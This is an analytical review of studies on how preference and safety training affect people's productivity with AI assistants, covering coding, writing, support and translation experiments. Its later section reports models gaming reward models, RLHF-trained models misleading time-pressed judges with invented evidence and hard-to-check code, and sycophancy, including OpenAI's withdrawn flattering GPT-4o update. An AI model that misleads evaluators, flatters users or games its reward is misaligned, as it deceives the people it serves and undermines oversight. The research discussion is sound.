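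The programmers' complaints reflect how developers trained the models. Autocomplete users disliked unfinished code. Base models of this kind have no trained signal for when to stop, so the researchers had to cut off each suggestion at an arbitrary length, 64 tokens on average. Chat users disliked reading long explanations when they only wanted code.

GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama on the HumanEval programming problems, but programmers who chatted with it were only about 8% faster than those who used Code Llama, and even that difference could be due to chance. An alignment tax of one or two points from preference training would therefore probably be too small to notice in a programmer's speed on tasks like these.

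### The GitHub Copilot trial

One early trial suggests that a model can make programmers much faster without any preference training. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022, shortly before Copilot's general release, and randomly gave some of them access to it. Everyone had to write a simple JavaScript web server that passed 12 automated tests, and faster programmers earned more. The control group could search the web as usual.

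Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The Copilot group therefore worked more than twice as fast, but the programmers guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by only 35%. Four people in the control group took more than 300 minutes, but the result held up when the researchers left them out.

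The trial used one short, standard task, and only 35 people in each group completed it. Peng and colleagues didn't examine the quality of the code beyond whether it passed the tests. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, which had an interest in the outcome.

Copilot at that time ran on Codex, an OpenAI model. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex as the first of a line of models pre-trained on very large collections of code. Preference training probably played no part, but this isn't certain because Peng and colleagues name Codex without describing how the version in Copilot was trained.

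The setup suited a base model because the code file that participants had to complete included the task description as a comment. A base model can naturally continue a unfinished program that follows a description of it, so participants could get useful suggestions without having to phrase a request. In the later experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, the models didn't have the description, which may be one reason the time savings were smaller.

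If Codex had no preference training, the trial shows that a model can make people much more productive on at least one task without it. Whether preference training would have increased the gain is unknown, because nobody in the trial used a tuned version of the model.

### Asking for text and continuing it

Tuning seems to matter most when a person has to ask for something in words, and least when the model continues the person's own text. Chang and colleagues call these ways of working "command" and "flow". A programmer in command mode pauses to describe what the code should do, while one in flow mode is already writing and wants the tool to finish the line or fill a gap in the file.

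Researchers compared base and tuned versions of two families of open programming models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on benchmarks for following instructions and for completing code. The tuned versions were better at following instructions but often worse at filling gaps in code. One typical fault was writing extra code around the missing piece, which broke the program. When the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model themselves, its ability to follow instructions improved over the course of training, while its ability to fill gaps generally declined. The size of the loss varied between the two families, and results for continuing code from left to right depended on the benchmark.

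These are tests of models alone, so they don't show that programmers lose time. But they suggest that a tuned model could be worse for some kinds of autocomplete. Editors such as Cursor now offer both ways of working, and their makers could use a different model for each.

Users also lose more time to failed attempts with a base model. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to write a request and read the reply, and a tuned model understands a plain request 90% of the time while a base model does so 50% of the time. A user would need an average of 1.1 attempts with the tuned model, or about 33 seconds, and 2 attempts with the base model, or 60 seconds.

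With autocomplete, the programmer writes no request, and ignoring a bad suggestion might take two seconds. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers accepted 11.3% of suggestions, or about one in nine. At two seconds each, nine suggestions take 18 seconds to read, which is worthwhile if the accepted one saves a minute of typing. A model can therefore be useful for autocomplete even if most of its suggestions are bad, though programmers in the experiment complained that frequent suggestions broke their concentration.

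The essay experiment described earlier fits the same pattern. Its writers asked for continuations of their own text and used GPT-3 about as much as InstructGPT.

None of these experiments tests the pattern directly. A direct test would need four groups of people doing the same task, one for each combination of model (a base model or its tuned version) and interface (chat or autocomplete). If the pattern is right, people should be much more productive with the tuned model in chat, but only slightly more productive with it, or no more, in autocomplete. Lee and colleagues varied the model but kept to one interface for each task, while Mozannar and colleagues changed the model and the interface together.

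*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out that developers such as Meta don't release the versions between the base model and the tuned one. With an ordinary pair of open models, even that experiment would therefore measure the effect of all post-training.

### How far the results apply to newer models

The basic difference between base and tuned models remains, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows with the two versions of Ministral 3, a recent small model. People who type plain requests would therefore probably still do better with a tuned model, but we can't infer how much better from the gaps measured with GPT-3.

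Most experiments on programmers compare working with one assistant to working without one, so they can't show whether people are more productive with a tuned model than with a base model. Workplace studies tend to have the same limitation. Mozannar and colleagues list 12 earlier studies of programmers working with language models, and each used only one model.

Two experiments from 2026 do vary the training, but more narrowly. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people held short conversations with models that differed in how their developers personalised them. Participants were willing to pay more for the fine-tuned models than for one that relied on prompting. Willingness to pay measures how much people valued the models, not how much work they got done.

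*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes closer to measuring productivity. It compared an assistant before and after it was trained to ask users about unclear requests, with 76 people and 456 rounds of work. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant, compared with 4.9 before the training, and got better results. But they read and wrote more text each time they responded, so answering fewer questions didn't necessarily save them time.

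## What do productivity studies of deployed assistants show?

In most studies, people did short writing, translation, support and consulting tasks faster with a chatbot, by roughly 15% to 40% depending on the study and the measure. The quality of their work usually stayed the same or improved. But in one trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools on code they already knew well. It is hard to tell from these results which part of a model's training matters, because nearly all the studies compare a finished product with no product.

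### What a comparison with no assistant measures

Economists call this an identification problem: several explanations fit the data equally well, and the design of the study offers no way to choose among them. Let Y stand for a worker's output per hour. The gain from a deployed assistant is then the sum of four steps:

$$Y_{\text{deployed}}-Y_{\text{none}} = (Y_{\text{base}}-Y_{\text{none}})+(Y_{\text{helpful}}-Y_{\text{base}})+(Y_{\text{safe}}-Y_{\text{helpful}})+(Y_{\text{deployed}}-Y_{\text{safe}})$$

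An assistant's total effect on productivity is the sum of the effects of adding a base model, then helpfulness training, then safety fine-tuning, then safety classifiers. The base model's effect includes that of the interface, which every version needs. A study that compares workers with and without the assistant measures only the total.

Suppose two insurance firms each find that their claims handlers close 13 claims an hour with an assistant and 10 without it. The missing steps could look like this:

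| Claims closed per hour | No assistant | Base model | With helpfulness training | With safety fine-tuning | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 10 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 13 |
| Firm B | 10 | 12 | 12.2 | 13 | 13 |

At firm A, safety fine-tuning lowers each handler's output by 0.3 claims an hour. At firm B, it raises output by 0.8, perhaps because the model no longer drafts rude replies that the handler has to rewrite. Both firms would report a total gain of 30%. A firm deciding whether to buy the product needs only that total, which is what most researchers set out to measure.

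### Three studies of access

Much of the debate about chatbots at work rests on three studies. Noy and Zhang had professionals write short business documents in early 2023 (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer support agents as their employer introduced an assistant (*Generative AI at Work*, 2023). Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested staff at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026).

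| Study | People | Assistant | What varied | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 | Access, at random | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | A customised GPT model that suggests replies | Whether and when each agent got access | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | Access, and a short guide to prompting, at random | 12.2% more tasks done, 25.1% faster, better quality; worse on one task chosen to defeat the model |

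Noy and Zhang's participants each did two tasks typical of their occupation, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT and were told they could use it on the second. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that signing up took both groups similar effort. Professionals from the same occupations then graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, since a fifth of the people offered it chose not to use it and 10 to 20% of the control group used it anyway.

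A third of the ChatGPT group submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% edited the output, but they were active for only about three minutes after pasting it in. Their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the model's ability to turn a task description into a finished document at the first attempt. Base models are poor at this, so helpfulness training probably accounts for a large part of the 40%. This is an inference from experiments that compared base and tuned models, since Noy and Zhang had no base-model group.

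The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and a short prompt could describe them completely. In a survey two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT said it wasn't useful in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Two months after the experiment, 42% of the former ChatGPT group and 27% of the control group said they had used it in their jobs in the past week.

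### A workplace rollout

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied real work over many months. The agents they studied, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses that used one company's software. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes. The assistant suggested replies and links to internal documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to a few agents at a time, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had limited licences and only two people to run the training sessions.

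The researchers estimated the effect with the regression

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here y is the number of issues that agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term δ captures whatever affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and α captures how good each agent is in general. X is the agent's time in the job, and ε is everything else. AI equals 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the gain from access.

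Agents who received the assistant resolved 2.0 issues an hour beforehand and 2.5 afterwards, a rise of 25%. After adjusting for differences between agents, months and levels of experience, the estimated effect of the assistant is 15%, or about 0.3 issues an hour. This estimate is sound only if agents with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is plausible, because managers spread out the training sessions to keep enough staff on duty, but assigning access at random would have been a stronger guarantee.

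The productivity of less skilled and less experienced agents rose by about 30%. Agents who had the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents who had no assistant and more than six months of experience. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations dropped a little.

The assistant's maker fine-tuned a recent GPT model on customer conversations labelled by outcome, giving more weight to those handled by agents the company considered its best. It then trained the model further, using a process similar to InstructGPT's, to favour replies that showed empathy, gave the right documentation and avoided unprofessional language. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little data on a problem. The 15% productivity gain reflects the combined effect of all these features and three hours of instruction for each agent.

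Training an assistant to avoid unprofessional language is close to harmlessness training, though it has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. When agents had the assistant, customers wrote to them more politely and asked for a supervisor less often. The training in tone may have helped, but quicker answers might have had the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the assistant with a version that lacked that training.

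### When the assistant made consultants worse

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. Tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it. The gains in the table come from participants' work on 18 tasks inside the frontier, some creative and some analytical.

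A separate task lay outside the model's capabilities. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that the firm looked for a problem on which the model would give a wrong but convincing answer, and that one was hard to find. Without AI, 84% of the consultants solved the task, compared with only 60 to 70% of those using AI. The published abstract describes the drop as 19%, while MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* describes it as 19 percentage points. These figures imply success rates with AI of about 68% and 65% respectively, both within Mollick's range.

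This result shows that people can do worse with a chatbot than alone, even in their own field. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose the task knowing the model would fail at it. We also can't tell from the comparison whether GPT-4's preference training made its wrong answer more persuasive. Post-training had worsened GPT-4's calibration, which would not have helped the consultants judge its answer, but a base model might have given the same wrong answer.

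### Thirteen models for translators

Giving different workers different models comes closer to measuring the effect of training. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali randomly assigned each translator one of 13 language models or none. Each first translated a text without help, to measure skill, and then five more texts of about ten minutes each. Everyone earned $10, plus $2 for each text that three experienced translators gave an average rating of at least 6 out of 7.

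With any of the models, the average time fell 31.1%, from 601 seconds to 414. Grades rose from 4.51 to 4.71, a difference that could be due to chance.

Merali then compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each one. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the time translators took by 12.3% and raised their grades by a quarter of a point, and both results were statistically significant. Earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. Translators who had been slow on the first text gained most, saving 21.1% of their time, compared with 4.9% for the fast ones.

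We can't attribute the whole slope to size, because models trained with more compute tend to be newer, and newer models tend to have better data and more elaborate post-training. A translator who works faster with a larger model may be benefiting from its size, its data or its post-training.

Merali also used the results to estimate how much larger the gains in early workplace studies would be with newer models. In translation, a model of roughly the size used by the support agents would deliver about 55% of the gain from the largest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If support work scaled in the same way, the 14% gain in an earlier version of the support study would become 25.5% with the larger model. Nobody has tested whether it does, and it may not, because translation is among the occupations that language models affect most and the most experienced agents in the support study had little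 to gain.

### Thirteen models for consultants, analysts and managers

A year later, Merali (2025) repeated the design with more varied work in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a report on a company's expansion, analysing a marketing test or evaluating contracts with suppliers. A typical task took 26 minutes. Each person again worked with one of 13 models or without one. Acceptable work earned $15, and work that experienced peers graded at least 5 out of 7 earned $30.

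| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of having any model | 31.1% less time | 81.3% more base pay per minute |
| Average grade out of 7, without and with a model | 4.51 and 4.71 | 3.32 and 3.91 |
| Time saved per tenfold increase in compute | 12.3% | 6.3% (could be due to chance) |
| Effect of tenfold compute on the grade of assisted work | +0.25 points | None (analytical and writing tasks only) |

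Base pay was fixed for each task, so base pay per minute could rise only if people worked faster. It rose by 81.3%, which would mean 45% less time per task if everyone had sped up equally. With bonuses included, earnings per minute rose by 146%.

The gain was $1.58 a minute for analysis and writing. For tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a project chart and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 a minute and could have been due to chance. However, participants had only a plain chat window, and current assistants can carry out many such steps themselves.

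The central result is that people needed about 8% less time for each year by which a model was newer. Merali calculated this by relating the logarithm of time taken to the number of months between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the model's release. People with no model counted as month zero. Unless the calculation separately allows for the jump from no model to any model, some of that jump will appear as progress over time. For example, if all 13 models had saved exactly 20%, a line through the results would still slope downwards, because the people with no model would be the slowest group and are placed at month zero.

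### Compute and everything else

Merali divided the yearly gain into a part due to compute and a remainder. In logarithms, the total gain was 0.083 a year. A tenfold increase in compute was worth 0.0608, and compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period, which is 0.785 of a tenfold increase. The division is therefore

$$\underbrace{0.083}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{0.785\times 0.0608}_{\text{compute: }0.048} \;+\; \underbrace{0.035}_{\text{everything else}}$$

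The paper's abstract attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to "algorithmic progress", while its discussion gives 58% and 42%. The rounded figures above give 58% for compute. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the compute estimate, which has a p-value of about 0.31, so its standard error must be about as large as the estimate. The data are therefore consistent with compute contributing nothing or explaining the whole gain.

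Merali includes alignment only in the remainder, along with better architectures, training procedures and data, and elsewhere adds users' own learning. The remainder is a net figure, so 44% is not a ceiling on what alignment contributed. Better data might have saved 4.5% a year while heavier safety fine-tuning lost 1%, leaving the same 3.5%. Preference training could also have supplied all of it. The 13 models presumably all had some post-training, since people used them by chatting, so the experiment compares better and worse post-training rather than tuned and untuned models.

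Merali projects from these results that language models could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation, based on a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and the average gain on those tasks. For the gain, Merali starts at 81.3% and assumes savings of 8% a year for five more years, which gives 175%. Starting instead from the 15% gain measured among support agents in a real workplace, the same calculation gives about 8%. The projection therefore depends heavily on whether half-hour tasks on a recruitment website resemble ordinary jobs.

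### Why better models did not produce better reports

Better models made people faster in the 2025 experiment but did not improve the quality of their work. Merali used the same rubric to grade what the models wrote on their own for the analysis and writing tasks. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best exceeded 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 working alone and about 4.35 working with a model, whichever model they had.

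People improved the drafts of the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 before editing. But when they used the strongest models, whose drafts scored 5 to 6, they handed in something worse than the model could have produced alone. Merali concludes that people can improve a draft only when it is not much better than what they would write, and that otherwise their changes pull it towards their own standard.

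Another possible reason is that people gave the model only part of the task or described it badly, and so never saw the better draft. They may also have aimed for work that was just good enough. A grade of 5 doubled their pay but a 7 earned nothing more, and nobody knew what grade a piece would get, so finishing quickly was reasonable. The average doesn't show whether people spoiled excellent drafts or never asked for them.

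The two studies where quality did vary with the model involved simpler requests. Translators could paste in the whole text, and Noy and Zhang's writers mostly submitted what ChatGPT gave them. Quality may depend on how much of the model's answer ends up in the final document, and more of it does when the request is easy to state and the worker changes little.

A small alignment tax would therefore be as hard to notice in the quality of these reports as in programmers' speed. It would matter more where the model's answer goes straight to a customer.

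### Two models in a support bot

Peng, Swiatek and colleagues (2023), in *AI Revolution on Chat Bot*, studied such a case at Microsoft, where a bot helped programmers with login and access problems. Nobody checked its answers before users saw them. The old bot led users through fixed menus to a document, while the new one used the same documents to answer questions in plain language. Users who were still stuck could pass the problem to an engineer.

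Among sessions in which people used the bot, 17.1% ended with an engineer under the old system and 7.9% under the new one. From July to October 2023, the researchers also randomly assigned sessions to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Users passed 8.4% of problems on to an engineer with GPT-3.5 and 10.0% with GPT-4, based on about 200 sessions each. The difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about 4 points lower than GPT-3.5's to 7 points higher.

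At the time, a question cost 7.5 cents with GPT-4 and 0.3 cents with GPT-3.5. The company allowed ten minutes of an engineer's time for each problem, which would cost $10 at $60 an hour. At that rate, GPT-4 would cover its extra 7.2 cents per question if it prevented one more referral to an engineer in about every 140 questions. The trial was far too small to detect a difference of that size, so it doesn't show which model was better value.

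The result does suggest that a more capable model adds little for finding the right paragraph in a manual. Most of the benefit came from letting people ask in their own words, which both models allowed. Fewer referrals don't necessarily mean better answers, though, because a user who gets a confident wrong answer might also not call an engineer.

### Programmers who felt faster

A trial by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed that it is hard for people to judge their own working speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

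The programmers listed the repairs and new features they planned to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did the researchers decide at random whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also choose not to use AI. The measure was

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

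A negative value means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

Work that took 100 minutes without AI would thus take 119 minutes with it, but the programmers would believe it had taken 80. In the GitHub Copilot trial, programmers underestimated how much the tool had helped them. Self-reports can therefore overstate or understate the benefit, which weakens the evidence from any survey that asks staff how many hours a chatbot saves.

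Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They regard several as specific to the setting, where programmers knew the code extremely well and the projects had exacting standards. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The researchers don't claim that AI slows down programmers in general, and they say newer models could well speed up the same work. The tools date from the first half of 2025, and coding assistants have since become far more capable.

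Becker and colleagues defined each task before deciding whether AI was allowed, so padding could not count as output. This is an advantage over many larger studies of programmers. Earlier field studies found increases of 14 to 51% in lines of code, saved changes to a project, or pull requests (proposals to merge a change), but all of these can rise without more work getting done. An assistant may write ten lines where a programmer would have written five, or a programmer may split one change into three pull requests.

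The slowdown could come from the models, from Cursor, or from the time people spent writing requests and checking answers, so it is not evidence that preference training makes programmers slower.

### What follows for safety fine-tuning

These studies show that a chatbot can be useful for ordinary office work after safety fine-tuning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both trained to refuse harmful requests, and people worked considerably faster with them. The studies don't show whether the same people would have gained more or less from a helpful-only version.

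*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts typical productivity gains at 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in workplace experiments. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and most used GPT models or products built on them. Pooling more studies that compare GPT-4 with no assistant would measure the total gain more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much each training step contributed.

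The studies also don't show whether anyone would have deployed the assistant without safety training, because every worker in them already had permission to use it. Among the people in Noy and Zhang's follow-up who weren't using ChatGPT at work, about a third said that their workplace didn't allow it or that it was usually unavailable during the day. An experiment that gives workers access can't show whether safer behaviour would persuade employers who ban ChatGPT to allow it.

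Comparing workers who have a helpful-only model with workers who have its safety-trained counterpart would take a very large experiment. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, writing times had a standard deviation of about 15 minutes, and people with ChatGPT took 16 minutes on average. If safety fine-tuning changed that average by 2%, or about 20 seconds, a simple comparison would need roughly 33,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% change with the same probability would take about 1,300 people in each group.

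These numbers would be smaller if each person did many tasks, since much of the variation is between people. The support company had 1.2 million chats from agents using its assistant, which is the right scale for such a test.

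## When does a model people prefer fail to help them?

Preference training can make a chatbot more popular without making it more useful, especially when the people judging its answers can't check whether the answers are right. It can also reward flattery and length. Simulations show the effect clearly, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of it. It is less certain how often ordinary training makes a model misleading, because the best-known experiment with human judges had serious flaws.

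Approval usually goes along with usefulness and is easier to measure, so it serves as a proxy. A labeller can compare two summaries in a few minutes, but learning whether either one helped somebody make a decision might take weeks. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Programmers' preferences were already a poor guide to their speed with coding assistants. Training on preferences could widen the gap between approval and usefulness, because it favours anything that raises approval, whether or not it helps.

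### Optimising a reward model too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Then they optimised a chatbot against the smaller models.

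As the smaller reward model's score went up, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

R is the gold score, and d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot. The constants a and b come from fitting the data and differ between the methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

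With larger reward models, b was smaller. For reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1). These invented figures, with a at 1, show the effect:

| Distance from the starting model (d) | Gold score, smaller reward model (b = 0.5) | Gold score, larger reward model (b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
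| 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 7.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

A developer who stopped at 4.5 would get the best result from the larger reward model, but would have passed the best stopping point with the smaller one. The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the reward model's own score, because that score would still be rising.

Using a larger chatbot or penalizing the KL divergence helped less than one might expect. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. The penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

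Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen chatbots write very long answers for this reason in other experiments. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall alone. If the model's score were true quality plus independent noise, and the two varied equally, an answer that scored two points above average would be one point better than average. Picking ever higher scores would still improve quality, but only half as fast as the scores suggest.

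Overoptimization also occurs in methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rates.

The simulation covers only the gap between a reward model and the judgements it learned from. If people choose answers that merely look right, even a reward model that copied their judgement perfectly would reward those answers.

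### An experiment with hurried judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after RLHF. In one task, a model with seven billion parameters answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program to solve a problem. People judged answers to 250 questions per task without being told whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

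The 35 judges for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

The reading task used two reward models in separate experiments. One was trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, and the other on judgements of arguments in this kind of task. In the programming task, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students mostly wrote a few simple tests.

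| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often judges approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% and 48.2% | 42.9% and 58.5% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | 46.7% and 70.2% | 41.0% and 65.1% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges still took care, since they used the full three minutes for reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

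### Flaws in the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the models trained to answer questions about a passage had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The training program cut each passage off so early that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being correct.

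Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human judges.

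Wen and colleagues withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say many companies also shorten text during training.

The reading results therefore show what can happen when a reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones. They don't show that standard RLHF usually has this effect, and a developer who supplied the full text probably wouldn't see a change of the same size. The programming result is stronger, although the training program also shortened about a third of those problems. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

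### Agreement and flattery

A model can also win approval by agreeing with users or flattering them, which researchers call sycophancy. A manager who asks for comments on a weak budget may prefer praise to a list of errors, and may rate the praise highly because the errors haven't caused problems yet.

Recent comparisons suggest that much sycophancy starts before preference training, which researchers often blame for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. One benchmark describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user would be expected to agree with the user about half the time.

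| Share of answers that matched the user's opinion | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across all three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterward.

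*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between giving weight to a claim placed before the question and dropping an answer after the user objects, two behaviours that a single score can mix together. The researchers studied 13 versions of open models. In every family, the base model already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But base models largely kept their answers when the user simply objected. Every version with post-training dropped its answer more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as uncertain ones.

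The two studies reached conflicting results about base models in conversation. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than tuned ones did. In their tests, the objections escalated to include reasons and citations, and a language model graded the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and compared answers held with similar confidence. Neither result supports the view that sycophancy comes only from preference training. A worker who disputes a correct answer still has reason to be wary if the chatbot promptly agrees.

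### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and had also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

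The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

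OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to give spot checks more weight and to let some users opt in to early testing. OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but the company calls it an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

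The feedback came from the people the model was supposed to help, so hiring labellers who better represented users wouldn't have solved the problem. OpenAI needed to measure something other than whether people liked the answer.

### Length and formatting in public rankings

Public rankings of chatbots create another incentive to optimise for approval. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores.

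Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended that model to allow for presentation:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

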